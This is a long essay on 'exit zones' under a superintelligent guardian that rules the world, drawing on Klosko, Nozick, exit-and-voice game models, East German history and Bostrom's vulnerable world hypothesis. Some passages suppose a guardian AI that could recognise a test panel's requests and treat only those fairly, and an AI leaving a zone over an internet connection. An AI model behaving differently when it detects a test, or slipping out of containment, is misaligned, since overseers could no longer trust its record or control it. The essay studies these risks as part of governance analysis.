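These designs exempt people from a government's rule to different degrees. People under a guardian might opt out of its services, its laws, its monitoring or its core prohibitions, and each would be a larger concession by the guardian than the one before.

Leaving the guardian's services is the easiest form of exit. Klosko discusses schemes in which people who refuse to consent lose benefits such as state schools, student loans and public parks. He argues that they should pay lower taxes and be free to set up alternatives or buy the state's services for a fee, as out-of-state students pay higher tuition at American state universities. He also wants exceptions for services that children and other dependants need. On these terms, a community could refuse the guardian's hospitals, run its own, and still pay the guardian to treat a rare cancer.

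A community that opts out of the laws makes its own rules on property, marriage, trade and taxes, while the guardian still watches for anyone who breaks the core prohibitions. Nozick's framework and Alexander's archipelago both fit this arrangement.

Leaving the monitoring means that the prohibitions still apply but the guardian no longer watches people inside the zone. It might check what crosses the border, or rely on the community's own inspectors and act only when it has evidence of danger. The nearest precedent is in a different part of Nozick's book, where he imagines a protective agency that sells its services to nearly everyone in a territory, and a few "independents" who live among its customers without joining. The agency may stop an independent from using dangerous methods against its customers, but it may not interfere when two independents settle a quarrel in a way that satisfies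 both.

A community that also opts out of the core prohibitions has seceded, and its territory is no longer an exit zone. Beran's territory for dissenters would count as seceded if people there had no obligations to the state at all, as a pure theory of consent seems to require. Kukathas's archipelago would too if its lack of a superior authority is taken literally, though he was writing about tolerance, not about dangers such as pathogens.

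| What people leave | What they gain | What the guardian still does | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Their own schools, hospitals and welfare | Makes and enforces all the laws | The benefit schemes that Klosko discusses |
| Laws | Their own courts, taxes and family law | Watches for breaches of the core prohibitions and stops them | Nozick's framework, Alexander's archipelago |
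| Monitoring | Life without being watched | Guards the border and acts on evidence of danger | Nozick's independents |
| Core prohibitions | Full independence | Nothing | Beran's dissenters' territory, Kukathas's archipelago taken literally |

Walzer's resident aliens at home belong before the first row of the table, because they still receive the services and live under the laws, and give up only their political rights and some military duties.

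A community might not want to leave in this order. Some people would gladly keep the guardian's courts and hospitals if it stopped watching them. Whether a guardian could safely stop watching is a separate dispute. In what follows, the 200,000 leave the services and the laws but remain bound by the core prohibitions.

### Hobbes's choice

Have people in a zone left the guardian's rule if it still forbids them to do certain things? Klosko ran into a similar problem while looking for a way to let people refuse a government without exiling them.

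He thinks Walzer's proposal fails because resident aliens at home must still obey the law, pay taxes and help to repel invaders. These are among citizens' most important obligations, and they would fall on people who had explicitly refused to consent. Withholding schools and parks doesn't solve the problem, because the police and the army would still protect these people, who would either benefit at other people's expense or owe something they never agreed to.

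Klosko therefore imagines a state that withdraws its protection too. If burglars rob Haddock, who has refused to consent, the police ignore his call. He may have to wear special clothes so that officers know not to help him, and criminals will soon learn what the clothes mean. People can either promise to obey or go without the state's protection. Klosko calls this "Hobbes's choice", after the philosopher who described life without government as a war of all against all.

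The choice is brutal, but it seems at first to pass Klosko's independence condition, because the state has only stopped helping Haddock and put him back where he would be without a state.

But without a state, Haddock could defend himself however he liked. He could form an armed band with others in his position, or attack a neighbour before the neighbour attacked him. No functioning government can allow that on its territory. If it forbids these things and also refuses to protect him, it makes him worse off than he would be without a state. A promise he makes to escape this position is coerced. Klosko concludes that the government must either coerce people like Haddock or let them use force as they see fit, and that it can accept neither.

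A zone with its own territory avoids much of this difficulty. Haddock's armed band is intolerable because he lives among people who have accepted the state's police. The 200,000 live mainly among themselves, so they can have a police force and even a militia without threatening anyone else. The core prohibitions don't stop them from using rifles to drive off raiders.

The difficulty returns with threats that rifles can't stop. Without a guardian, a community that feared engineered diseases could create dangerous strains to prepare vaccines against them, and a community that feared someone else's AI could build its own. The core prohibitions rule out both. If the guardian lifts the prohibitions for the 200,000, they become independent, but anyone among them who wants to start a pandemic is also free to try. If it keeps the prohibitions but withdraws its protection, they are in Haddock's position.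 If it keeps both, they are probably far safer than they would be alone, but they are living under an authority they have refused.

The guardian would almost certainly do the last of these, since it can't protect everyone else from a pandemic without protecting the zone. The 200,000 therefore escape Haddock's fate but end up in a roomier version of Walzer's arrangement, with duties they never accepted.

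The prohibitions also leave the 200,000 with no defence against the guardian. If it turned on them, perhaps only another superintelligence could protect them, and they are forbidden to build one. When an ordinary state disarms its dissenters, they can still hope for help from abroad, but the 200,000 would have to trust the guardian to keep respecting their charter.

### Paying people for what they may not do

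Nozick replies to part of this. He thinks a community may sometimes forbid a risky activity, but only if it compensates the people the ban disadvantages.

His example is a man with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If other people ban him from driving for their own safety, they should compensate him, because the ban puts him at a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars. They owe him only enough to remove that disadvantage, which is less than the full cost of his taxis, since he no longer has to buy and run a car. Compensation is due here because driving is a normal part of nearly everyone's life. Nobody owes it to a man who is stopped from playing Russian roulette on others, or to a manufacturer who loses money by having to use a safer process.

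The independents are in a position like the driver's. Suppose one of them believes that a customer of the agency has robbed him, and he decides whom to punish by consulting tea leaves. The agency is allowed to stop him, because he might easily punish the wrong person. But if he can't threaten to punish the agency's customers, he can't protect himself from them. The customers who gain from the ban must therefore make sure he gets protection against them, at a reduced price if he couldn't otherwise afford it.

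For the 200,000, a ban on releasing a deadly pathogen is like the ban on Russian roulette, and nobody owes them compensation for it. The ban on building a superintelligence is harder to classify. It applies to everyone, and building one is hardly a normal activity. But protecting oneself is, and the ban removes what may be the only effective means of doing so. If Nozick is right about the independents, the rest of the world owes the 200,000 protection from the dangers they are no longer allowed to handle in their own way. That could include vaccines for their hospitals, warnings of outbreaks and a defence against hostile AI systems from outside.

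A guardian could easily provide all of this, but people would argue about how much it owed. Nozick admits that his principle is hard to apply by sorting actions into usual and unusual ones, because the sorting depends so much on how one describes them. Russian roulette, for example, can also be described as having fun in a dangerous way, which other people are allowed to do. Similarly, the guardian might say that a laboratory in the zone was engineering a pathogen, while the laboratory's director said she was doing medical research.

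The guardian also can't make good one loss by itself. It can protect the 200,000 from everyone else, but its promise to protect them from itself depends entirely on its willingness to keep it. Compensating them for that loss would require someone else who could restrain the guardian.

Klosko briefly considers Nozick's reply and rejects it. If the state protects people who refuse to consent, they lose little by refusing, so Hobbes's choice no longer gives them much reason to consent unless the state forces them to pay, "as in Nozick's argument". And if the state imposes its protection on them, they again have political obligations that they explicitly refused.

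He is a little unfair to Nozick about the payment, since *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* allows independents to refuse the agency's fee and go without its protection. But his main objection still holds, because an independent who declines the protection still has to obey the ban. The objection is stronger for the 200,000, who can't decline the protection either.

Nozick would not have seen this as a defeat, because he didn't claim that the independents consent. He thought that an agency has only the powers that its customers have as individuals. A person may stop a stranger from playing Russian roulette on her, and she may ask an agency to do it for her. On this view, the guardian enforces the core prohibitions for the billions of people a breach would endanger, and it doesn't need the consent of the 200,000, just as she doesn't need the stranger's.

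This is a good argument for the prohibitions, but it has an awkward implication that Nozick recognized. Everyone has the same right as the agency to judge which procedures are dangerous, but only the agency is strong enough to enforce its judgment against everyone else's. If the 200,000 sincerely believe that the guardian is the greatest danger humanity faces, they have as much right as it does to act against a danger, but even with compensation they have no means of doing so.

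### Which parts of the rule people can consent to

A zone's founders can clearly consent to its laws by voting for its charter and moving in or staying. Whether their children consent is a separate dispute.

The best evidence that people outside the zones consent would be their answer to a direct question. The guardian could ask every 18-year-old to choose between its full rule and life in a zone. Ancient Athens had a somewhat similar procedure, in which young men applied at 17 to become citizens, though Klosko mentions that an applicant whom the city turned down could in some circumstances end up as a slave. That risk illustrates how a choice becomes less free as the alternative becomes harder to bear. If the guardian kept its zones poor, or made everyone who said no move to one, its question would come close to the demand to consent or emigrate. People should be able to refuse at least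 its services, and perhaps its courts, without moving.

Nobody can consent to the core prohibitions in this way, inside a zone or outside. The 200,000 might sign a charter that includes them, even gladly, but the guardian would have enforced the prohibitions if they had refused. Their signature would show that they find the prohibitions reasonable, which matters a great deal on Rawls's view of legitimacy, but it would not give the guardian a right it lacked before.

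The prohibitions therefore need a justification that doesn't depend on consent. They mostly require people not to endanger everyone else, and the ordinary duty not to harm others justifies that requirement. That duty less easily explains why the 200,000 should admit inspectors or help to pay for them. Klosko (2014) offers a possible explanation in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*. He argues that a person can have an obligation to those who provide national defence because it is indispensable, and that this obligation doesn't rest on the claim that the person would have consented. Protection from engineered pandemics is at least as indispensable as defence against invasion.

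This argument could justify more than defenders of exit zones want. In his earlier article, Klosko warned that if fairness or gratitude can explain why people who refuse to consent must still pay taxes and defend the country, it will also support a general obligation to obey the law. People in exit zones would then have to accept the guardian's curriculum and inspectors after all. The best answer is to limit the argument to indispensable benefits, such as protection from a pandemic, which would exclude the guardian's opinion on what children should read. The argument would then entitle the guardian only to what it needs to provide those benefits.

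The 200,000 could still have chosen almost everything about how they are governed if enforcing the ban on pathogens only takes two inspectors visiting the zone's laboratories every spring. But if it takes a sensor in every kitchen, a rule they never agreed to will be part of their daily lives, even though they wrote all their other laws.

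## First dispute: does voice still work when no one can leave?

If the guardian insists on a sensor in every kitchen, the 200,000 can complain, march and vote against it. Defenders of position two think that a strong enough voice can make the guardian's rule legitimate even though nobody can leave. But much of the research on exit and voice suggests that rulers listen to people because they might leave. If so, closing the last exit would weaken everyone's voice, including that of people who never wanted to leave.

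### What an outside does for those who stay

Emigration is only one of the checks that people lose under a guardian. Bostrom notes that when one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology and scientific knowledge may also reach it from abroad, and more successful societies may inspire its people to reform it or rebel. None of these processes would operate in a bad singleton.

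Competition and invasion can remove a bad government even if its own people keep quiet. Foreign examples work through voice, because people who have seen a better-run society know what to ask for. Some evidence for this comes from Germany. In 1945 American and British troops occupied part of what later became East Germany, then handed it to the Soviet Union. In *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021), Luis Martinez, Jonas Jessen and Guo Xu compare municipalities on either side of the line where the armies met. During the uprising of 1953, places that the Western Allies had occupied first were about 15 percentage points more likely to see protests, a large difference given that only about 22 per cent of the municipalities in the sample saw any. The difference remained when they compared only places along the same stretch of the line. A short spell of different rule seems to have made people readier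 to protest eight years later, but Soviet troops put down the uprising.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies inside itself to make up for the missing checks. One way would be to create exit zones that people could move between and that could supply examples and new ideas. But no zone could overtake the guardian or intervene against it, and a bad singleton would have little reason to keep zones that made it look bad.

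In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers the worst case, a totalitarian government that rules the whole world. He wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing he could say about past totalitarian regimes was that the main ones did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. In both countries the worst period ended when a ruler died, but an AI may never die.

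Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admitted that the figure involves guesswork. Because it includes futures in which no world government forms, his estimate for a future with one should be higher. On Econlib (2008) he warned that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for something worse. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy builds on Caplan's argument and offers a guess that, even if a world government is established, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two is far below 50 per cent. The post still describes the risk as serious because the result would be so terrible.

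### A game of exit and voice

A guardian could ignore its people without becoming totalitarian. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) use game theory to work out when a government will listen. Hirschman treated decline as an accident that managers would want to correct if they knew about it. Clark, Golder and Golder instead assume that the government has deliberately taken something from a citizen or group of citizens, for instance by raising a tax.

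The government took something with a value of 1. The citizen can leave, complain or stay quiet. Clark and colleagues call staying quiet "loyalty", but in their game people stay quiet because they are powerless to do anything else, not because they feel any special attachment to the government.

Three other numbers determine the result. E is what leaving is worth to the citizen, where staying and accepting the loss is worth 0. L is what the government gains by keeping her, perhaps through her investments or political support. c is the burden complaining puts on her, which could be an afternoon's effort or a prison sentence.

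| What happens | Citizen's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays quiet | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and the government gives back what it took | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, the government ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, the government ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

One solves the game by working backwards from the last decision. Suppose that complaining reduces a skilled worker's payoff by 0.2, that she can leave for a life worth 0.5, and that the government values keeping her at 2. If it ignores her complaint, she will leave, because leaving then gives her 0.3 and staying gives her −0.2. The government can predict this, so it gives back what it took, which leaves it with 2 rather than the 1 it would get by ignoring her. She ends up with 0.8, more than the 0.5 she would have had by leaving at once.

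Now suppose the government closes the border, so trying to leave is worth −1 to her. The government values her as much as before, but if it ignores her complaint she will stay, since −0.2 is better than −1.2. It can therefore keep both the citizen and what it took from her, which earns it 3, while giving way would earn it only 2. She knows it will ignore her, so she doesn't complain and gets 0.

Finally, suppose that the border is open again and leaving is worth 0.5, but the government values keeping her at only 0.5. It gets 1 if she leaves and 0.5 if it gives back what it took, so it will ignore any complaint. She does best by leaving immediately, because complaining first would reduce her payoff from 0.5 to 0.3.

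So a government gives way only if the citizen can credibly leave and the government values her more than what it took. In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything. It takes nothing from people whom it needs and who could leave, so they get their way without having to speak up. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family whose motto is "To be, not to be seen" and who reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s.

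People who can't leave may still do well if the government doesn't know they can't, because it may give in when they threaten to leave. Nobody could bluff a guardian this way, because everyone, including the guardian, would know there is nowhere to go.

### A ruler who needs nobody

A superintelligent guardian that permitted exit zones would probably resemble a government that does not need its citizens. If machines can do all the work and keep order, it needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes how advanced AI could put human rulers in a similar position. He argues that the owners of capital have always depended on other people's labour and skills. With capable enough AI and robots, a country's output and military power would no longer depend on its population, and elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education.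 He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

In the game, the 200,000 get 0 under such a guardian if they have nowhere to go. If the guardian opens a zone worth 0.5 to them, they can move there and recover half of what they lost. The zone protects them but gives them no leverage, because the guardian has no more reason than before to treat the people outside the zone well.

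Gehlbach's earlier *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) suggests that people might also stop organising. In the model, citizens and leaders divide a benefit worth 1. If the citizens have organised, the two sides bargain over it. If not, the leaders offer just enough to stop them leaving. Suppose leaving is worth 0.2 to the citizens. If the leaders would have nothing without them, organised citizens get 0.6 and unorganised ones get 0.2. But if the leaders would still have 0.7 without them, organising raises the citizens' share only from 0.2 to 0.25, which is hardly worth the effort.

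Gehlbach thinks this may help explain why many Russian workers in the 1990s quietly accepted long wage delays. The delays were concentrated among employers that dominated the local labour market and had little to fear if workers left. People under a guardian might likewise give up on protest even if no one forbids it.

The 200,000 may still have some leverage, because the outcome in Clark and colleagues' game depends on whether the government values them more than what it took. A guardian that gains almost nothing from running their schools might hand the schools over for a little goodwill. It would be much less likely to give up something it considers important, such as monitoring.

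Oil states are the nearest existing comparison. A government funded by oil doesn't have to tax its people, so it has less reason to accept limits on its power in return for their money. Clark and colleagues argue that oil revenue makes it harder for a democracy to emerge but need not harm one that already exists. Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States had firmly established democratic institutions before they earned much from natural resources.

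This suggests that a guardian's founders should set up its courts, assemblies and renewal votes while it still needs people. It is less clear that these institutions would last, because the guardian might later rely on no one. Norway's government, by contrast, has oil but still relies on Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, and they could refuse an order to close parliament.

### What happened when people could leave

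Every ruler in history has needed other people, but how easily people could leave has varied. Hirschman took his examples of very easy exit from anthropology. Among the Kayapó of central Brazil, whoever lost a formal duel had to leave the village, even if half the community had taken part. The Mbuti of Central Africa moved camp every month, which gave people who had quarrelled a chance to separate.

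These departures kept disputes from getting worse, but Hirschman could not tell whether leaders who lost followers then treated the rest better, because the anthropologists had recorded little about it. He reasoned that some bands must have improved, since otherwise the best-run band would have absorbed all the others, but he admitted that large bands might have been hard to run. His examples are therefore good evidence that exit protects people who leave, but weak evidence that it improves government for those who stay.

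His examples of movable wealth are better evidence of influence. Adam Smith observed that a landowner can't take his land abroad, but an owner of capital who faces an intrusive tax inquiry can move it to another country and end all the industry it supported. Because governments needed capital that its owners could move, those that tried to tax it settled for very loose estimates of what people owned.

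Hirschman also describes a case that helps position two. In the largest and most powerful countries, owners of capital may feel that they have nowhere else to go. He expected them to use voice instead, trying to sway public opinion and policy, and expected reforms to follow where the system clearly needed them. He thought Victorian England and the twentieth-century United States fitted this pattern. If he is right, being unable to leave can make people more active in politics. But these were rich people whom governments had strong reasons to listen to, and he drew a broad historical comparison without testing a hypothesis.

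The most detailed evidence comes from East Germany. Even after the Berlin Wall went up, at least 10,000 people a year emigrated to West Germany, and the government encouraged some of its loudest critics to go. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* is based on more than 20,000 pages of declassified emigration applications. Active opponents and pensioners were more likely to get permission to leave, and professionals were less likely. The government apparently let troublemakers go and kept people whose skills it needed. It also punished active opponents for applying, perhaps to keep others from protesting just to get out. The files can't show what these opponents would have achieved if they had stayed, but the regime evidently thought it was better off without them.

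In 1989 exit seemed to have the opposite effect. After Hungary opened its border with Austria in May, tens of thousands of East Germans escaped that way, and huge protests followed at home. Hirschman (1993) attributed the protests partly to the state's failure to stop the flight, which showed that it was losing its authority. Clark and colleagues add that the protests revealed the government's dependence on its people, which the long quiet had concealed.

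But East Germans also had other reasons to protest that year. Gehlbach points out that the Soviet Union had not intervened when Poland and Hungary began to change, and that its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, publicly supported reform. Protest must have looked much less dangerous than in 1953. Leaving and protesting became easier at about the same time, so we can't tell from the national story alone how much the open border contributed.

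Comparisons within the country help a little. Gehlbach reports that Pfaff and Kim (2003) found that counties and municipalities with more departures had more protest, but only up to a point, beyond which more departures went with less protest. A likely explanation is that the first departures encourage the people who remain, but heavy losses leave too few of them to organise. This is a correlation, so other differences between the places may account for some of it. Pfaff's later book on the revolution, *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), develops a theory of how exit and voice affect collective action.

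Leaving can also be a form of protest. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that under authoritarian governments, leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people. People under a guardian with no exit zones would lose this option too.

By offering exit zones, a guardian could get rid of its critics as East Germany did, even if it didn't intend to. Suppose that 52 per cent of the world's voters want to end its rule at the next renewal vote. Then 5 per cent of the electorate, all of them opponents, move into zones and lose the right to vote on the guardian. Opponents now make up 47 of every 95 remaining voters, or 49.5 per cent, so the guardian stays. People in zones should therefore keep their vote on the guardian, which is only fair, since they still live under its core prohibitions. It would be harder to replace what they might have contributed to protests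 and arguments in the places they left.

### The case for voice with no way out

In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa thinks that both formal models leave out how people come to organise, which he sees as the heart of politics. He takes an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. Nobody can live without water or get it more cheaply elsewhere. Because they are all trapped, people who would never have protested alone may join together. Schoppa adds that people who stay in one place for a long time form ties with their neighbours that make it easier to organise.

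In his view, voice also gives rulers information they lack. A cautious dictator could double the price of water, then triple it, and stop at the first signs of unrest, long before anyone could overthrow him. Schoppa cites a study of agricultural societies by Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), who found that rulers were more likely to set up councils where they had trouble judging how much tax farmers could bear.

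He concludes that governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible. In between, people have enough choice to keep them from organising but not enough to frighten the government. If he is right, exit zones that are hard to reach could be worse for voice than no zones at all. His curves illustrate his argument, though, and aren't plotted from data. He calls for experiments and observational studies across the full range, from easy exit to none.

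His reasons for optimism are weaker when the ruler is a superintelligence. The dictator has to worry about unrest because enough of it could bring him down, and he has to guess how much people will put up with. A guardian might predict that more accurately than the people themselves could. The study of councils may even count against position two. If rulers consult people because they can't see how those people are faring, a ruler who can see everything has less reason to consult anyone.

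Schoppa's argument is stronger where the ruler and the people want some of the same things. He thinks this is true of democracies, whose leaders want the economy to grow so that voters will re-elect them. A guardian that can ignore election results doesn't need to be re-elected, so any interest it shared with the people would have to come from how people built it.

### A guardian that wants to listen

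The best reply for position two is that a guardian could listen to people because its builders made it care about them, even if it had nothing to lose by ignoring them. An AI whose aims match those of the people it serves is called aligned. Gehlbach leaves room for an aligned ruler. His model implies that leaders always have an incentive to suppress voice, but he limits this claim to leaders whose preferences differ from their citizens'.

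Clark and colleagues' game can show what alignment would change. Suppose the government adds the citizen's payoff to its own, multiplied by a number *a* for how much it cares about her. If she complains and can't leave, giving way is worth L + *a*(1 − c) to the government, and ignoring her is worth 1 + L − *a*c. The difference is *a* − 1, so the government gives way if *a* is greater than 1, meaning it cares more about her having the benefit than about keeping it for itself. L cancels out because she stays whatever the government does, so a government that cares enough will give way even if it doesn't need her.

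A government like this would never knowingly have taken the benefit. If people have something to complain about, it has made a mistake. This restores Hirschman's original assumption that things go wrong by accident and the people in charge want to fix them. Voice then works by informing the government, so no threat is needed.

But caring about people is different from doing what they ask. Suppose the 200,000 want to run their own schools, and the guardian predicts that their children will learn less. If it cares only about how well the children's lives go, it may listen, understand the request and still refuse, as loving parents often do with their children. For voice to work among adults, the builders would have to make the guardian respect people's decisions even when it thinks they are wrong, at least when those decisions wouldn't break the core prohibitions. And if only the guardian's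 own character made it listen, its subjects would still be dominated in Philip Pettit's sense.

### How people could find out

Evidence about human rulers can't settle whether such a guardian is possible, because no human ruler had builders who could choose his motives. Some of it should still apply. Critics will be keener than contented people to move into a zone, whoever is in charge, so the danger of losing the most vocal people is probably as real under a guardian as it was in East Germany. The studies are a much poorer guide to how a guardian would react. Irish politicians in the 1950s and East German leaders in 1989 responded to emigration because they feared for their countries or their own power, so their behaviour reveals little about how a ruler without such needs or fears would treat a complaint.

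A guardian that listens to people because it cares about them will behave much like one that listens only because it needs them, as long as the need lasts. A new guardian might still depend on people to run its power stations, and the founders might still be able to switch it off. Good behaviour in the early years would therefore be weak evidence that it cares.

A more informative test would look at people who have no leverage. An independent panel could write pairs of equally reasonable requests, then randomly assign one request in each pair to a group the guardian relies on and the other to a group it could safely ignore. If the guardian granted both groups' requests equally often, leverage would probably not be why it grants them. The panel could repeat the test every few years, as machines took over more of the work people do for the guardian. If the builders' claim is true, the powerless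 groups' success rate should not fall.

The panel should also count how often the guardian grants requests that it has advised against. If it agrees only to things it would have done anyway, people's complaints are not influencing it. Because people may keep quiet out of despair, the panel would also need to ask them in secret what they would request if they thought the guardian would listen.

All of these tests share the weakness that Tony Rost found in judging a superintelligence by its record. If the guardian can tell which requests come from the panel, it can treat those fairly and ignore the rest. The founders would do better to start testing before they hand over power, on weaker systems that are built the same way but are less likely to recognise a test. They would then have to hope that a much more capable system would behave as the weaker ones did once it no longer needed anyone.

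## Second dispute: would exit zones bring back catastrophic risk?

A guardian could listen carefully to the 200,000 and still refuse to stop watching them, because it must also protect everyone outside their zone. The core prohibitions apply inside exit zones, but a ban on engineering pathogens does little if nobody can detect violations. The risk from a zone therefore depends on how closely the guardian monitors it and whether one poorly monitored zone could endanger the whole world.

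### Black balls

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent anything.

Bostrom's main example supposes that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would want to keep the easy method secret, but to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. Other people would work it out anyway. Governments could confiscate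 batteries and glass, but some people would hide theirs, and Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers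 the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A guardian ends this condition worldwide, but an unwatched zone restores it in a small part of the world. Suppose that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. The world would contain 8,000 such people, and a typical community of 200,000 would have less than a one in five chance of containing any. An unwatched zone's risk could be higher because people can move, and anyone planning a pandemic would have a strong reason to settle in the one place where nobody is watching. A zone's admissions policy may therefore matter more than its size.

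### What stays inside and what gets out

A reactor meltdown or failed harvest in the zone may kill thousands of residents and hardly affect anyone else. Even if all 200,000 residents died, that would be 0.0025 per cent of the world's population, far below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. His hypothesis therefore gives the guardian no reason to regulate the zone's reactors or farms, although the guardian might have other reasons to send help.

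A contagious pathogen is different because it can spread from one person to everyone. A nuclear weapon is somewhere in between. The explosion is local, so the danger to outsiders depends on whether anyone can carry the weapon out or launch it.

Superintelligence may be the clearest case of a danger that spreads. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, campaigns for a ban on building it. Its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty claims that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Many AI researchers think this is too pessimistic. A newly built AI would also face the guardian, an established superintelligence with an enormous head start. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, doubts that a head start would be enough. He argues that destroying things has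 always been easier than protecting them, and that an AI with no interest in its own survival could use weapons that nothing can defend against.

### Fifty zones for ten thousand years

Suppose the guardian permits *n* zones, and that each year each zone has a chance *p* of starting a catastrophe that spreads. A single zone gets through a year safely with probability 1 − *p*. All the zones get through *T* years with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *nT* times, which is very close to exp(−*npT*) when *p* is small. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 1 − exp(−*npT*). For 50 zones the results are:

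| Yearly chance per zone | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Small chances of catastrophe add up, as with Somin's yearly risk of dictatorship, and the number of zones matters as much as the number of years. To keep the total risk over 10,000 years below 1 per cent, a single zone would need a yearly chance of catastrophe below about one in a million. With 50 zones, the yearly chance in each would have to be below about one in 50 million.

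Nobody knows *p*, and we would learn very little about it from a good safety record. If 50 zones went 150 years without a catastrophe, those 7,500 safe zone-years would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly chance per zone was below about one in 2,500. Showing that it was below one in 50 million would take 50 zones about three million years without a catastrophe.

Uncertainty about *p* also changes the total risk. Suppose the guardian thinks *p* is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in 100 million, and is the same in every zone. The risk over 10,000 years is then about 50 per cent, the average of the 99 and 0.5 per cent risks that the two values give. Putting the average value of *p* into the formula would give 92 per cent, which is far too high. In this example, the risk depends mainly on whether such weapons are easy to make.

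The formula also assumes, probably wrongly, that zones fail independently and that *p* never changes. A discovery that makes pathogens easier to build would raise the danger in every zone at once. But Bostrom points out that a vulnerability can close when someone develops a good enough defence, perhaps a vaccine that takes only days to design and distribute. If *p* started at one in 100,000 and halved every century, the total risk from 50 zones would never exceed about 10 per cent, however long they lasted. The guardian can make zones safer without watching anybody, by improving everyone's defences.

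### Ways to watch a zone

A guardian can lower *p* directly through several safeguards, but the most effective ones tend to restrict freedom the most.

| Safeguard | Risk that remains | How much exit survives |
|---|---|---|
| Border checks | Anything that gets out without passing a checkpoint | Nearly all, since nobody watches life inside |
| Control of materials | Weapons that people can make from ordinary supplies | Most, but the zone depends on outside suppliers |
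| Inspections | Projects that fit between visits | Much if visits are rare, little if they are weekly |
| Permanent sensors | Whatever the sensors miss, and misuse by the guardian | The zone's own laws and services, but no privacy from the guardian |
| Distance | Anything that can travel as far as the settlers did | Possibly everything, if the guardian stays behind |

Border checks work better against weapons that someone has to carry than against a disease, which could leave the zone in a bird or in a traveller who feels healthy. Quarantine would have to last longer than the disease can go undetected, and whoever designed the pathogen might have made that period long on purpose. An AI might be able to leave the zone with only an internet connection.

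Controlling materials has the best precedent. Article III of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without that material, so inspectors can concentrate on it and don't need to search every home. Bostrom proposes something similar for biology, in which a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order and nobody else would need to own the machines. The 200,000 could then live without surveillance, though their hospitals would have to buy DNA from outside.

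Advanced chips might play the same role for AI, but controlling them would become less effective over time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a limit on computing power would not stop AI from becoming more capable, because algorithms and training data would keep improving. The guardian would have to keep lowering the limit, and might eventually have to control ordinary computers.

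Dangerous work can go undetected between inspections. Suppose a group needs 30 days to make a pathogen and any inspector who arrives in that time will notice. If surprise visits come at random about once a year, the chance of catching the group is about 8 per cent. With roughly one visit a week, the chance rises to nearly 99 per cent, but weekly visits to every building would be hard to distinguish from permanent surveillance.

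Bostrom thinks the world would need ubiquitous real-time surveillance to have a general ability to deal with black balls. A guardian could do this less intrusively than human police, by looking only for signs of forbidden work and discarding everything else. But residents would have to trust that it was doing so. They might reasonably prefer simple sensors that detect a few chemicals, can't record a conversation, and are easy for residents to take apart and check. These sensors would miss more, however, including any method their designers hadn't thought of.

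If engineering a pandemic takes a large laboratory and rare supplies, controlling materials and carrying out a few inspections may be enough. If it can be done in a kitchen, the guardian would need its sensors, and it would be in Szilard's position. It could refuse to explain the danger, leaving people unable to judge whether the sensors are necessary, or it could explain and teach them how to start a pandemic. It could instead let the zone choose a few scientists, who would see the evidence and swear to keep the details secret. That would be far from perfect, but without something like it, the guardian could justify any amount of surveillance by citing dangers it can't describe.

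### Ten light years away

Distance is the only safeguard that could give people a place outside the guardian's reach. Suppose settlers travel to a star ten light years from Earth. If the guardian saw the first signs of a forbidden project there, those signs would be ten years old, and anything it sent to stop the project would take at least another ten years to arrive.

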